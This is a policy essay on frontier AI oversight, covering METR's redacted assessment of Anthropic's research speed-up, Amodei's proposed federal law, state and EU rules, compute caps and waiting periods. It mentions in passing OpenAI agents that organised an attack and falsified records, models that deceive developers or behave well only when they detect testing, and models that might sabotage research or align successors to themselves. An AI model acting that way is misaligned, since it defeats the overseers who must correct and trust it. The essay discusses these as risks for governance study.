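Anthropic's August risk report is the best example of what outside evaluators with inside access can add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private data that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

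The public statement was accurate but incomplete, and outsiders could not have seen how close the figure was to the line. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI-driven research. The disagreement is mild, but it concerns a judgment that a company has reason to make in its own favour.

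METR published the review on 5 November, together with its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The estimate took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

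Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

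METR's other evidence is important because the scores alone do not settle much: an acceleration of 1.1 would hardly matter, while one of 2.9 would be alarming. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year. Lorica also notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

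Readers cannot assess most of that other evidence, because Anthropic had it removed. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and explained that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret it as a whole. The public therefore had to rely on METR's judgment of this ambiguous evidence. The headline number was reported more widely than the doubts about it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summed up the finding as AI development "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, but left out METR's restriction to well-specified tasks.

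The November assessment fell far short of the standard that Cotra (2026) had set six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued in a personal capacity that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outsiders can form their own views. She said this would also let other labs copy what works, let scientists with no stake in the industry join the debate, and let everyone tell rigorous evaluators from overly friendly ones. Cotra thought that the Hugging Face investigation came fairly close to this standard, and that a careful reader could interpret it about as well as its authors.

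Cotra also disagrees with Apollo Research about what evaluators should do with their access. Apollo Research wants them to confirm or refute developers' safety claims. Cotra thinks most of those claims are too vague to test and that evaluators should investigate the big questions themselves. Both views have some support so far. When Anthropic put a number on its acceleration, METR could check it. But checking claims would not have uncovered how OpenAI's agents organised the July attack, because the company had made no claim about swarms.

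### How far promises can go

Companies can act quickly on voluntary commitments. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture six days after Amodei's essay, and METR's new access about a month after the essay. METR's first findings from high-access work at the company appeared three weeks after that. Congress could hardly have held a hearing and drafted a bill in that time.

They also let companies and evaluators experiment before anyone writes rules. Anthropic acknowledged in September that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Lawmakers passing a law that month would have had to guess. By December they could draw on practical experience, including the discovery that the right to publish is much less useful when the company can redact the evidence.

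Amodei makes another argument, which he calls the Race to the Top. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Altman's quick promise to admit evaluators fits this account, but it was an easy promise to match because it did not require OpenAI to train more slowly or give up a product. Competition for staff may spread practices of that kind much more easily than ones that would make a lab lose its lead.

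The weakness of the voluntary route is that the company decides which evaluators to admit, how much they see and whether they stay. The labs with the most to hide also have the least reason to invite anyone in. Cotra supports companies that slow down on their own, but expects that lasting safety will probably need shared standards, enforced across the industry and internationally. Amodei has moved in the same direction, and in November he asked Congress to make embedded evaluators compulsory. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, told Axios that there was "no path forward without regulation".

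VandeHei and Allen complained that eleven weeks had brought no new laws, which was a little unfair because Congress seldom passes a major law so quickly. Their complaint about the lack of real enforcement is more serious, because the accord's signatories never agreed to any, and more time will not change that. If METR's team found a fault serious enough to justify holding back a valuable model and Anthropic disagreed, METR could publish its conclusion, but Anthropic could redact much of the evidence and release the model anyway.

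## Amodei's outline for a federal law

In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress for a law under which the government could overrule a lab that wanted to go ahead with an unsafe model. He calls his proposal an early outline, and Congress would still have to write most of the definitions, deadlines and penalties. It has five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks of every new frontier model when they start training it and again when they start using it internally. They also tell the public about serious incidents.
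2. A government agency, or testers that it licenses, must test frontier models.
3. Every frontier lab admits embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable new model goes through a waiting period before the lab may use it to improve later ones.
5. The government slows the growth of capabilities across the industry. It does so by blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds when safety and security have not improved to match.

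Under Amodei's outline, the government could block a public release, internal use or a training run, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The first three principles would supply the evidence for such a decision.

Amodei had moved towards this position over several months. In a June essay, he compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that a regulator should be able to block or reverse the release of unsafe ones. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from the same month, proposed a power to "block or deter" deployment, along with limits on heavy-handed regulation. The November outline explicitly adds training and internal use, a large extension that would cover the internal stages of development, where the July attack on Hugging Face began.

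According to Quartz (2026), the law suggested in the June framework would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a rich lab that sells nothing, even though such a lab would be exempt from most of the duties in California's law.

### What the law already requires

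California's *SB 53* (2025) was the first US state law to address catastrophic risks from AI. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify and respond to dangerous capabilities, but each company chooses its own thresholds. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state's emergency services office a confidential summary of any assessment of internal use about every three months. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the $500 million revenue threshold.

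An amendment signed in March brought New York's RAISE Act into line with California's law, according to the privacy association IAPP. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations and lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write further reporting rules. Large developers may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. This is less like a licence than it sounds, because the statement mainly covers ownership and contact details and the fine for not filing it is $1,000 a day.

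The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has that risk. Developers must test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can make a company restrict or withdraw a model on the European market, but it has no clear power to stop a training run in California.

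| | California and New York | EU AI Act | What Amodei would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Public summary at release; confidential summaries on internal use | Developer must assess and reduce systemic risks | A new assessment whenever training or internal use begins |
| Serious incidents | Confidential report to the state | Report to the AI Office | Public disclosure |
| Testing of models | By the developer, under its own framework | By the developer; the Commission can run its own tests | Mandatory tests by an agency or licensed testers |
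| Embedded evaluators | No requirement | No requirement | Required at every frontier lab |
| Power to block | None | Models on the European market | Release, internal use and training |

Illinois's AI safety law is the first to require outside audits, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's lawmakers considered such audits but dropped them.

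California came close to gaining the power to block AI models in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required safety protocols before training began and prohibited the release or use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. It would also have created a state board to oversee frontier models, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it set strict standards by model size without enough regard to where companies used the models. That summer, Anthropic had asked lawmakers to narrow the state's powers under the bill to act before any harm occurred. Amodei is now asking for a strong federal version of those powers.

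*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, defends the states' approach. It argues that regulation should start with transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason to let an agency update test methods rather than fix them in the statute, but it is a weaker reason to give nobody the power to act on what companies disclose.

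### Risk assessments and incident reports

The first assessment would have to be largely a forecast, because there is no finished model to test when training starts. It would be based on the planned computing power, smaller trial runs and the abilities of the previous model. The company can and should assess its security directly, however, because a thief could copy a partly trained model. Amodei also wants the assessments to cover alignment and monitoring. By the time internal use begins, staff can check whether the model deceives them and whether their monitoring detects the deception.

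Congress would have to define a "new" model carefully. Labs often improve an existing model by training it further, and a company could avoid an assessment by calling a large improvement an update. California's law covers "substantially modified" models but lets each developer explain in its framework when a modification is substantial. A federal agency could instead require a new assessment after a set amount of additional training or a set gain on a standard test.

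"Serious incident" is just as hard to define. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours, but both states define the term narrowly. Three of the four categories involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the July attack hurt no one. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records, but lawyers could argue for months about whether that met the definition.

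SB 53 is narrow partly by design. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers' changes to the bill included limiting some categories of incident to cases of actual harm, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removing assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements.

OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. As the title suggests, the Act may not compel such reports in every case.

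Amodei would make serious incidents public, but send key sensitive details to evaluators or regulators. Both states, by contrast, exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised totals once a year. Public disclosure would help other labs look for the same fault before it caused damage, so the definition of an incident should include near misses, as it does in aviation accident reporting.

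### Mandatory testing and embedded evaluators

An auditor might check that a company follows its procedure for detecting attempts to misuse a model, whereas a tester tries to misuse the model. Amodei wants tests to cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other key national security risks. He would let the government run the tests itself or license others to do it.

California has begun to build a licensing system for auditors. Newsom signed two bills on 9 September, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent AI verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers. OpenAI supported both bills and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements based on capability. The timetable is slow for this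 field, since at the pace METR reported in November, time horizons would double about seven more times before the register had to open.

A licence also does little good if the labs choose and pay their testers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their products and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. The agencies gave high ratings to many bad mortgage securities. Congress could reduce this risk by having the federal agency assign testers and pay them from a fee on all the labs.

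If embedded evaluators were compulsory, their access would no longer depend on the company's consent. A regulator with the power to block a model could also read their unredacted findings. Congress would still have to decide who chooses the evaluators and how much the company may redact.

### The power to block

Blocking a release is the most familiar of the three powers, much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can refuse to certify an aircraft. The company keeps the model and can go on improving it. To block internal use, the government needs a way to know what staff and agents are doing inside the company, which embedded evaluators could provide. Stopping a training run is the most expensive for the company, because a large amount of hardware must sit idle or switch to other work. The evidence for stopping a run is also usually the weakest, since the model is unfinished.

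Amodei wants these decisions to follow a well-defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". American law already has a standard process in which an agency tells the company what it proposes and why, considers the reply, and gives reasons that a court can review. Courts can overturn a decision that is arbitrary or ignores important evidence. Agencies can often act first in an emergency and hear objections afterwards, as the FAA did when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

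An agency would have to keep some evidence secret. If it published everything showing that a model can break into a certain kind of network, it would also give others instructions for doing so. It could give the complete record to the company and the court, and publish its reasons without the technical details.

### A worked example

No bill yet sets a threshold for cyberattacks, so this example uses an invented one. A model meets the threshold if it can break into a well-defended company network, without human help, in at least half of its attempts.

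1. A lab begins training in January. Its risk assessment predicts that the model will cross the threshold in April and lists the safeguards that will be ready by then.
2. In March, a saved copy of the unfinished model succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts on a sealed practice network. The lab reports the result, which its embedded evaluators have also seen.
3. A licensed tester repeats the trial. Twenty attempts are too few to settle the matter, so the tester runs 200, and the model succeeds in 116. The true success rate is therefore probably between 51% and 65%, above the threshold.
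4. The tester turns to the safeguards. The lab's filters stop nearly all requests for help with attacks, but hired hackers posing as thieves reach a server that holds the model's weights. Security has not kept up with capability.
5. The agency tells the lab that it intends to stop the training run, and sends its evidence. If it thought a theft was imminent, it could order a temporary stop at once.
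6. The lab has two weeks to reply. It repairs the weakness and argues that training can safely continue, because nobody outside the company can use the model.
7. The hackers try again and fail. The agency lets training continue on isolated machines but forbids release, and any internal use with internet access, until the lab passes a test of its monitoring. It publishes its reasons, and the lab can appeal to a court.

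Even if the run in step 5 had been stopped, a thief could still have stolen the saved copy. The power to block is useful here mainly because it gives the lab a strong reason to fix its security quickly.

This case is also unusually easy to judge, since the hackers either reach the server or they don't. If the model instead passed every safety test, but its written reasoning suggested it knew it was being tested, the agency would have to decide how much to trust the results without an agreed method for doing so. Lifland thinks such contested judgment calls are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. He still wants the government to have the power, despite "many huge problems", because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

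### State laws and lawsuits

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 some in Washington tried to preempt state regulation of AI without putting any federal rules in its place, and Amodei publicly opposed them. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he now wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

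Software companies worry about having to follow many different sets of rules. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditing bills for this reason. State laws on frontier models have so far given little reason for this worry. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, finds an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. California and New York also let their regulators accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal rules are about as strict or stricter.

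A power to block would make the worry more serious, because a company can file two reports about one model but cannot both finish a training run and abandon it. New York's law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, so a similar law with a power to block could affect a model across the country. A sensible division would leave decisions about training to the federal government and let states add stricter rules on reporting and testing. Amodei's phrase "in most areas" would allow this division.

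In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) would let a federal law on frontier models preempt state laws only on the specific things it covers. He is more open to preemption on ordinary matters such as deepfakes, content labels and child safety.

Amodei wants to keep existing tort law, under which people sue for harm, fully in force. AI companies would be liable, in proportion to their fault, for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and complying with the new law would not give them immunity. If a model passed every federal test and criminals then used it to shut down a hospital, patients could still sue. The company could offer its test results as evidence of care, but the court could find that a careful developer would have done more.

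Congress would have to write this protection into the law clearly. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that federal approval of a medical device blocked many state lawsuits over its safety. The statute preempted state "requirements" that differed from federal ones, and the court held that the duties enforced in such lawsuits counted as requirements. Loose wording on preemption in an AI law could similarly remove the liability that Amodei wants to keep.

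Amodei also rejects the view that lawsuits alone can make AI safe, and Mowshowitz agrees. One reason is that a company can lose no more than it owns. If an accident could do damage worth ten times the company's value, the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little incentive to be careful. Victims can also sue only after the harm, which is too late if a catastrophe is irreversible.

### Thresholds or a cap on research computing power

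The AI Futures Project supports Amodei's first three principles but thinks his way of slowing the industry is wrong for now. Its main argument appeared on the same day as his essay. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticises rules that let a company proceed once it has made a convincing safety case, the engineering term for an argument that its model is safe.

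Westover's main objection is that nobody knows how to make a good safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on ad hoc judgments while the companies pressed them to approve. He expects regulatory capture, in which labs carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Vague standards would also make it easier for regulators to favour one company over another.

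He also thinks such rules would take effect too late. He compares them to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver expects. Other companies and countries would find it hard to believe a promise to stop later, whereas slowing down now requires a sacrifice that shows a lab is serious. A lab that fears a bad result also has a reason to avoid informative tests and public releases, so others would know less about what its models can do.

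Westover also objects to rules that consider only whether deploying a model would cause harm, because someone might steal the model or the methods behind it. This criticism applies less to Amodei, who would also block training and makes security one of the conditions for continuing.

The AI Futures Project would rather limit a resource that auditors can measure. Larsen and Dean propose that labs regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. A cap would then force labs to shift some computing power away from research that makes models more capable. In their example, a lab's share for such research falls from 64% to 19%, while its share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. The shares for safety research and for filters against misuse each rise from 4% to 11%. The lab would have more computing power to sell, which should make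 the cut to research easier to accept.

Westover also suggests other stopgaps, such as barring labs from using any model less than six months old for AI research. All of these could take effect before anyone agreed on how to measure danger.

The best argument against a cap is that it limits computing power, while the public cares about whether the resulting model is dangerous. Researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same hardware, so a lab under the cap could still train a dangerous model. Every lab would also face the same limit, however careful it was, and could not raise it by improving its safeguards. A threshold rewards such improvements because a lab with better security can proceed sooner.

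Auditors would also struggle to classify the research. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, so a lab could try to relabel much of its capabilities work as safety. Larsen and Dean recognise a related problem in their sample disclosure, which separates out the customer traffic that the lab also uses for training.

The alternatives are also unfinished. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in August that their ideas for domestic rules came from less than a week of brainstorming and that they hoped to have a firmer proposal within months. Leicht calls the available mechanisms for pacing generally "flawed" and notes that defending any one of them is much harder than endorsing the idea of pacing. Since all the available methods are imperfect, a threshold can still be worth having despite its flaws.

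Westover's objection is strongest for loss of control, where a capable model might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. Thresholds work better for cyberattacks or biological weapons, where testers can measure what a model can do and try to break the safeguards. Congress could use thresholds for those dangers and a temporary cap for loss of control while researchers develop better tests. Audited figures on computing power would be a useful first step, because nobody outside a lab can tell whether a cap is working without them.

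### Who would do the testing

The federal body closest to this job is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small unit of the Commerce Department that has tested models largely under voluntary agreements with companies. It cannot block anything. In 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, about a fortieth of what Anthropic and Accenture together plan to invest each year in outside evaluation. Even if the centre's budget has since grown severalfold, it is probably far too small for the task.

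The number of testers is a smaller problem than the budget suggests. METR's eleven-week study of progress at Anthropic took slightly more than half a person-year. If five labs each produced three new frontier models a year, and testing a model for each of four kinds of risk took as much work as that study, the government would need about 32 full-time testers. It would also need people to license outside testers, write the rules and defend its decisions in court, but a few hundred staff might be enough.

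Finding the right people would be harder, because the labs pay qualified testers far more than federal salary scales normally allow. Testing could also be too slow. Eleven weeks is about 70% of the current doubling time of METR's time horizons, so by the end of a test that long, the lab would often be about to replace the model. Embedded evaluators could shorten the work by starting before the model was finished.

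Congress could pay for all this with fees. The New York State Senate took this approach in the RAISE Act, which makes large developers share the cost of running the new office. The agency could then grow with the industry without waiting for Congress to increase its budget each year, though Congress would still have to let it pay competitive salaries.

Most of the institutions a testing law needs do not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made this point about a proposal OpenAI published in June, under which an evaluator could not block a deployment. The paper said that qualified assessors and definitions of thresholds were still missing, and that policymakers would have to do much of the work of creating them. Amodei's outline requires both, and they would have to be more reliable, because an evaluator's mistake could block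 a safe model or let a dangerous one through.

Aviation shows the risk of a regulator delegating too much of its work. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX, partly because it lacked the staff to do it all. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, before the agency grounded the rest. An AI agency with legal power but few experts would face the same pressure to rely on the labs' own assessments, which is how Westover expects dangerous models to get approved.

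## A waiting period before a new model may help build the next

Under one of Amodei's five principles, whenever a lab trained a significantly more capable model, it would have to keep that model out of its work on future models for a fixed time, whatever the safety tests found. Amodei describes this as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Most of his outline depends on scarce experts who can judge how dangerous a model is, but this rule needs much less judgement.

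### A spectrum of self-improvement

In a passage that Lifland reproduces, Amodei describes RSI as a broad spectrum and says people too often discuss it as though a company either does it or does not. At one end is work he calls mundane, which Anthropic and other labs have given to models for years, such as making the mathematical operations on their chips more efficient or writing code to filter data. At the other end is full RSI, in which each model builds the next and no human intervenes or understands how. He writes that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let it.

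The labs are now somewhere in between. In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that Claude was producing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to Fortune (2026). Engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had only about doubled in speed, so writing code was not the only limit on the pace of research.

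It would be hard to draw a line across this spectrum by listing tasks that AI may not do. Banning models from writing research code would set the labs back several years, and a narrower list would soon be out of date. A waiting period would instead restrict which models a lab may use. The lab could automate as much of its research as it liked, provided people had already had two or three months to study the model doing the work.

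The wait also limits how often one model can help build the next. If every model must wait 60 days before working on a successor, this can happen at most six times a year, and less often once training time is included. With a 14-day wait, the maximum is 26.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) formally models the whole research operation, including its human staff, as one system with three main quantities. The recursive gain is how much a stronger AI raises the productivity of later research. Frontier hardness is how quickly further improvements become harder to find. The delay is the time it takes for an improvement to add to research ability. A waiting period lengthens the delay without directly changing the other two quantities, so it can slow a runaway process but cannot rule one out.

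A waiting period alone would also not forbid full RSI. On day 61, a lab could tell its model to build a successor without supervision, without breaking the rule. The rest of the bill would have to prevent that.

### Amodei's terms and Anthropic's experiment

Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. The wait would apply to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", a phrase Congress would have to define.

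The AI Futures Project had proposed a much stricter version in August. Lifland and colleagues suggested that labs should automate AI research only with models that had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. They wanted to slow the whole transition to very capable AI and to postpone the point at which a model could sabotage research or secretly align its successor to itself. Older models are usually weaker, so the wait would postpone that point even if nobody learned anything in the meantime.

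Anthropic's own version is much shorter. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. In an extract quoted by Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*, Amodei writes that even a short delay prevents "the tightest version of the RSI loop", in which a new model immediately starts improving the next, and gives researchers more time to study the model first. Safety and security staff may still use the new model during the 14 days, and Amodei calls the wait an experiment, not a permanent commitment, as Parekh notes.

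The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, links the difference between 14 days and 60 days to commercial pressure from investors, who expect the labs to keep releasing competitive models. Amodei said Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

A 14-day wait leaves little time to study a frontier model. METR's assessment of Anthropic's progress took eleven weeks, which would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 14-day one. The 14 days also start when training ends, and a careful lab would probably spend some of them testing the model anyway.

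### What a wait costs in research time

A 75-day wait would set a lab back by less than 75 days, because the lab could keep using its old model in the meantime. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

Suppose that the old model makes a lab's research three times as fast as people could manage alone, and that the new model would make it four times as fast. During a 75-day wait, the lab does 3 × 75 = 225 days' worth of unaided research. With the new model it would have finished the same work in 225 ÷ 4, or about 56 days. The wait has therefore cost it about 19 days. For a wait of D days, the general formula is:

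**delay = D × (1 − 3/4)**

A 14-day wait costs 3.5 days by the same calculation. The lab pays this cost once for each generation of models.

The time a lab loses by waiting depends only on the ratio between the two speeds. The lab would lose half of the waiting period if the new model were twice as fast as the old one, and almost none of it if the new model were barely faster. This is a good feature in a safety rule, because the wait delays the lab much only when the new model is much better at research, which is also when people most need time to examine it.

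The wait should also have a stronger effect as progress speeds up. Suppose a lab must always use a model 75 days behind its best. If its best models double the speed of research every 300 days, the permitted model works at 84% of the newest model's speed. That falls to half if the doubling takes 75 days, and to an eighth if it takes 25 days, because the permitted model is then three doublings behind. In practice the wait would itself slow the doublings, so the gap would not grow quite like this.

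Amodei compares the wait to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). Control rods absorb neutrons in a nuclear reactor, which keeps the chain reaction from growing. The comparison is apt for a loop that is starting to run away, but less so for today's research, on which the wait would have only a mild effect.

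### How much delay the AI Futures model predicts

Real research does not proceed in equal steps from threefold to fourfold. The AI Futures Project has a simulation of AI takeoff, in which better AI speeds up research and the research produces better AI. Lifland used it to estimate how far a waiting period would push back two milestones:

- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** an AI as good at AI research as the best humans, which would fully automate the work.
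- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

A wait of 60 to 90 days delays the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. If a lab kept to a 14-day wait throughout the takeoff, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks. These figures are all medians, and Lifland stresses that the range of outcomes is wide.

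Gould and Bostock ran the same model to a later milestone, superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

| Length of wait | Cost per generation (invented speeds of 3 and 4) | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3.5 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
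| 60 to 90 days | 15 to 22.5 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The total delay can be longer than one waiting period because the lab has to wait several times before reaching each milestone. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is not even longer because research continues with the best model the lab may already use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

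Lifland's estimates for 60 to 90 days include two assumptions that he calls generous. He assumes that the wait starts in January 2027, when the new Congress will have just taken office, and that it applies to every incremental improvement in a model. Amodei would apply it only to significantly more capable models. A real law would start later and cover less, so it would probably achieve less than the table shows.

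The close agreement between the two sets of results is weak evidence that they are right, because both come from the same mathematical model, and nobody has observed the kind of takeoff it simulates. If a shortage of computing power for experiments limited research, for example, a newer AI model would speed up research less, so the wait would cause less delay and there would also be less of a runaway to prevent.

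These delays fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not provide it. They find that for waiting periods between 14 and 60 days, each extra day of waiting adds about 1.9 days of delay. If that rate held for longer waits, a full year of delay would require a wait of about six months. This rough extrapolation suggests that the agency's power to lengthen the wait may matter more than its initial length.

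Larsen and Dean estimate that the severe cap on research computing power they modelled would have a larger effect, about a year. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge the two approaches about equally good overall, with caps perhaps slightly ahead, but say they might well change their minds. Leaving politics aside, they would use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has longer-term, structural benefits. If one proved clearly easier to enact, they would back that one.

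### Many small upgrades

A lab could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Suppose a law applied only to models at least 10% more capable than the one before, on some agreed scale. A lab that released an internal upgrade of 4% every month would never trigger the wait, even though its model would be about 27% more capable after six months.

Congress could close this gap by comparing each upgrade with the last model that had completed its wait. The third upgrade would then have to wait, because it would be more than 12% better than that model. Lifland and Dean suggest another rule, which would let a lab use any AI no more capable than the ones it had trained a set number of months earlier. A lab would then gain nothing by retraining or renaming its models. But this rule would require reliable measurements of capability, so it would lose some of the simplicity that makes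 a fixed wait attractive.

Lifland and Dean also describe a freeze, which bars any model above a set level of capability from doing AI research. A freeze does not expire, so a lab could not wait it out. It would also require a regulator to decide in advance what level was too high, a judgement that a waiting period mostly avoids.

### Safety research that also raises capability

Anthropic's 14-day rule covers research "aimed at" improving capabilities. A safety team might use the new model during those two weeks to build a better detector of cheating in training. The team's aim would be safety, but a model that can no longer cheat has to learn to do its tasks properly, so the detector may also make the next model more capable.

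The team would comply with Anthropic's wording, which depends on the purpose of the work. Amodei's wording for the law is stricter. It says the new model could not "be used to enhance the capabilities" of future frontier models, which could cover the detector whatever the team intended.

For their proposed cap, Larsen and Dean count any work that raises capability as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. They admit that the category is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases. Applied to a waiting period, their approach would make it hard for a lab to pass off capabilities work as safety research. It would also stop labs from using their best model for some useful safety research, just when Amodei wants researchers to make progress on it. A regulator might do better to allow such mixed work during the wait but keep its results out of the next model until the wait is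 over.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) offers some theoretical support for taking this overlap seriously. It models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Under the rules Gan tested, committing a fixed share to safety early, before anyone knows how well safety research works, has little downside unless the safety work also advances capability.

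### A rival that does not wait

With the invented speeds above, Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about 18 days over five generations of models. A 75-day wait would delay it by about three months, which could be its whole lead over other American labs. This helps explain why Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days but has committed Anthropic to only 14.

A federal law would solve this problem among American labs but would not bind Chinese ones. A delay of three and a half to five months would use up much of an American lead of six to twelve months. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the US has other ways to hold China back and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the American advantage is larger than a count of months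 suggests, because the US has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American development would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

A lab could also get around the wait by renting a competitor's latest model for its research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, lists this among the things auditors would have to check. They would also have to confirm that no internal job was running the restricted model, and that the company was not doing the research through its public service and bringing the results back in. They would have to account for all the company's computing power too, since a hidden cluster could defeat any of these checks. Enforcing a wait requires much the same audit as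 enforcing a cap.

### When the clock should start

Dwarkesh Patel supports the waiting period but would start it later. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026), he proposes that the public be able to use a model for at least 90 days before it helps build its successor.

*Dwarkesh on public model release* (Yedidia, 2026) summarises Patel's argument that releasing a powerful model is less risky than letting it build the next one. On this view, a lab that does not trust its safeguards enough to release a model to the public should not trust the model with the lab's own research either. Patel also worries that labs have less and less reason to release their best models. He cites a leaked investor letter according to which about a third of all Claude use is now Anthropic's own, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. By the letter's estimate,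 more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude.

Patel's amendment would make the rule much stricter for Anthropic, which has paused general release of new frontier models. None of the unreleased models could help with capabilities research during the pause. The public would also find faults that the company's testers had missed.

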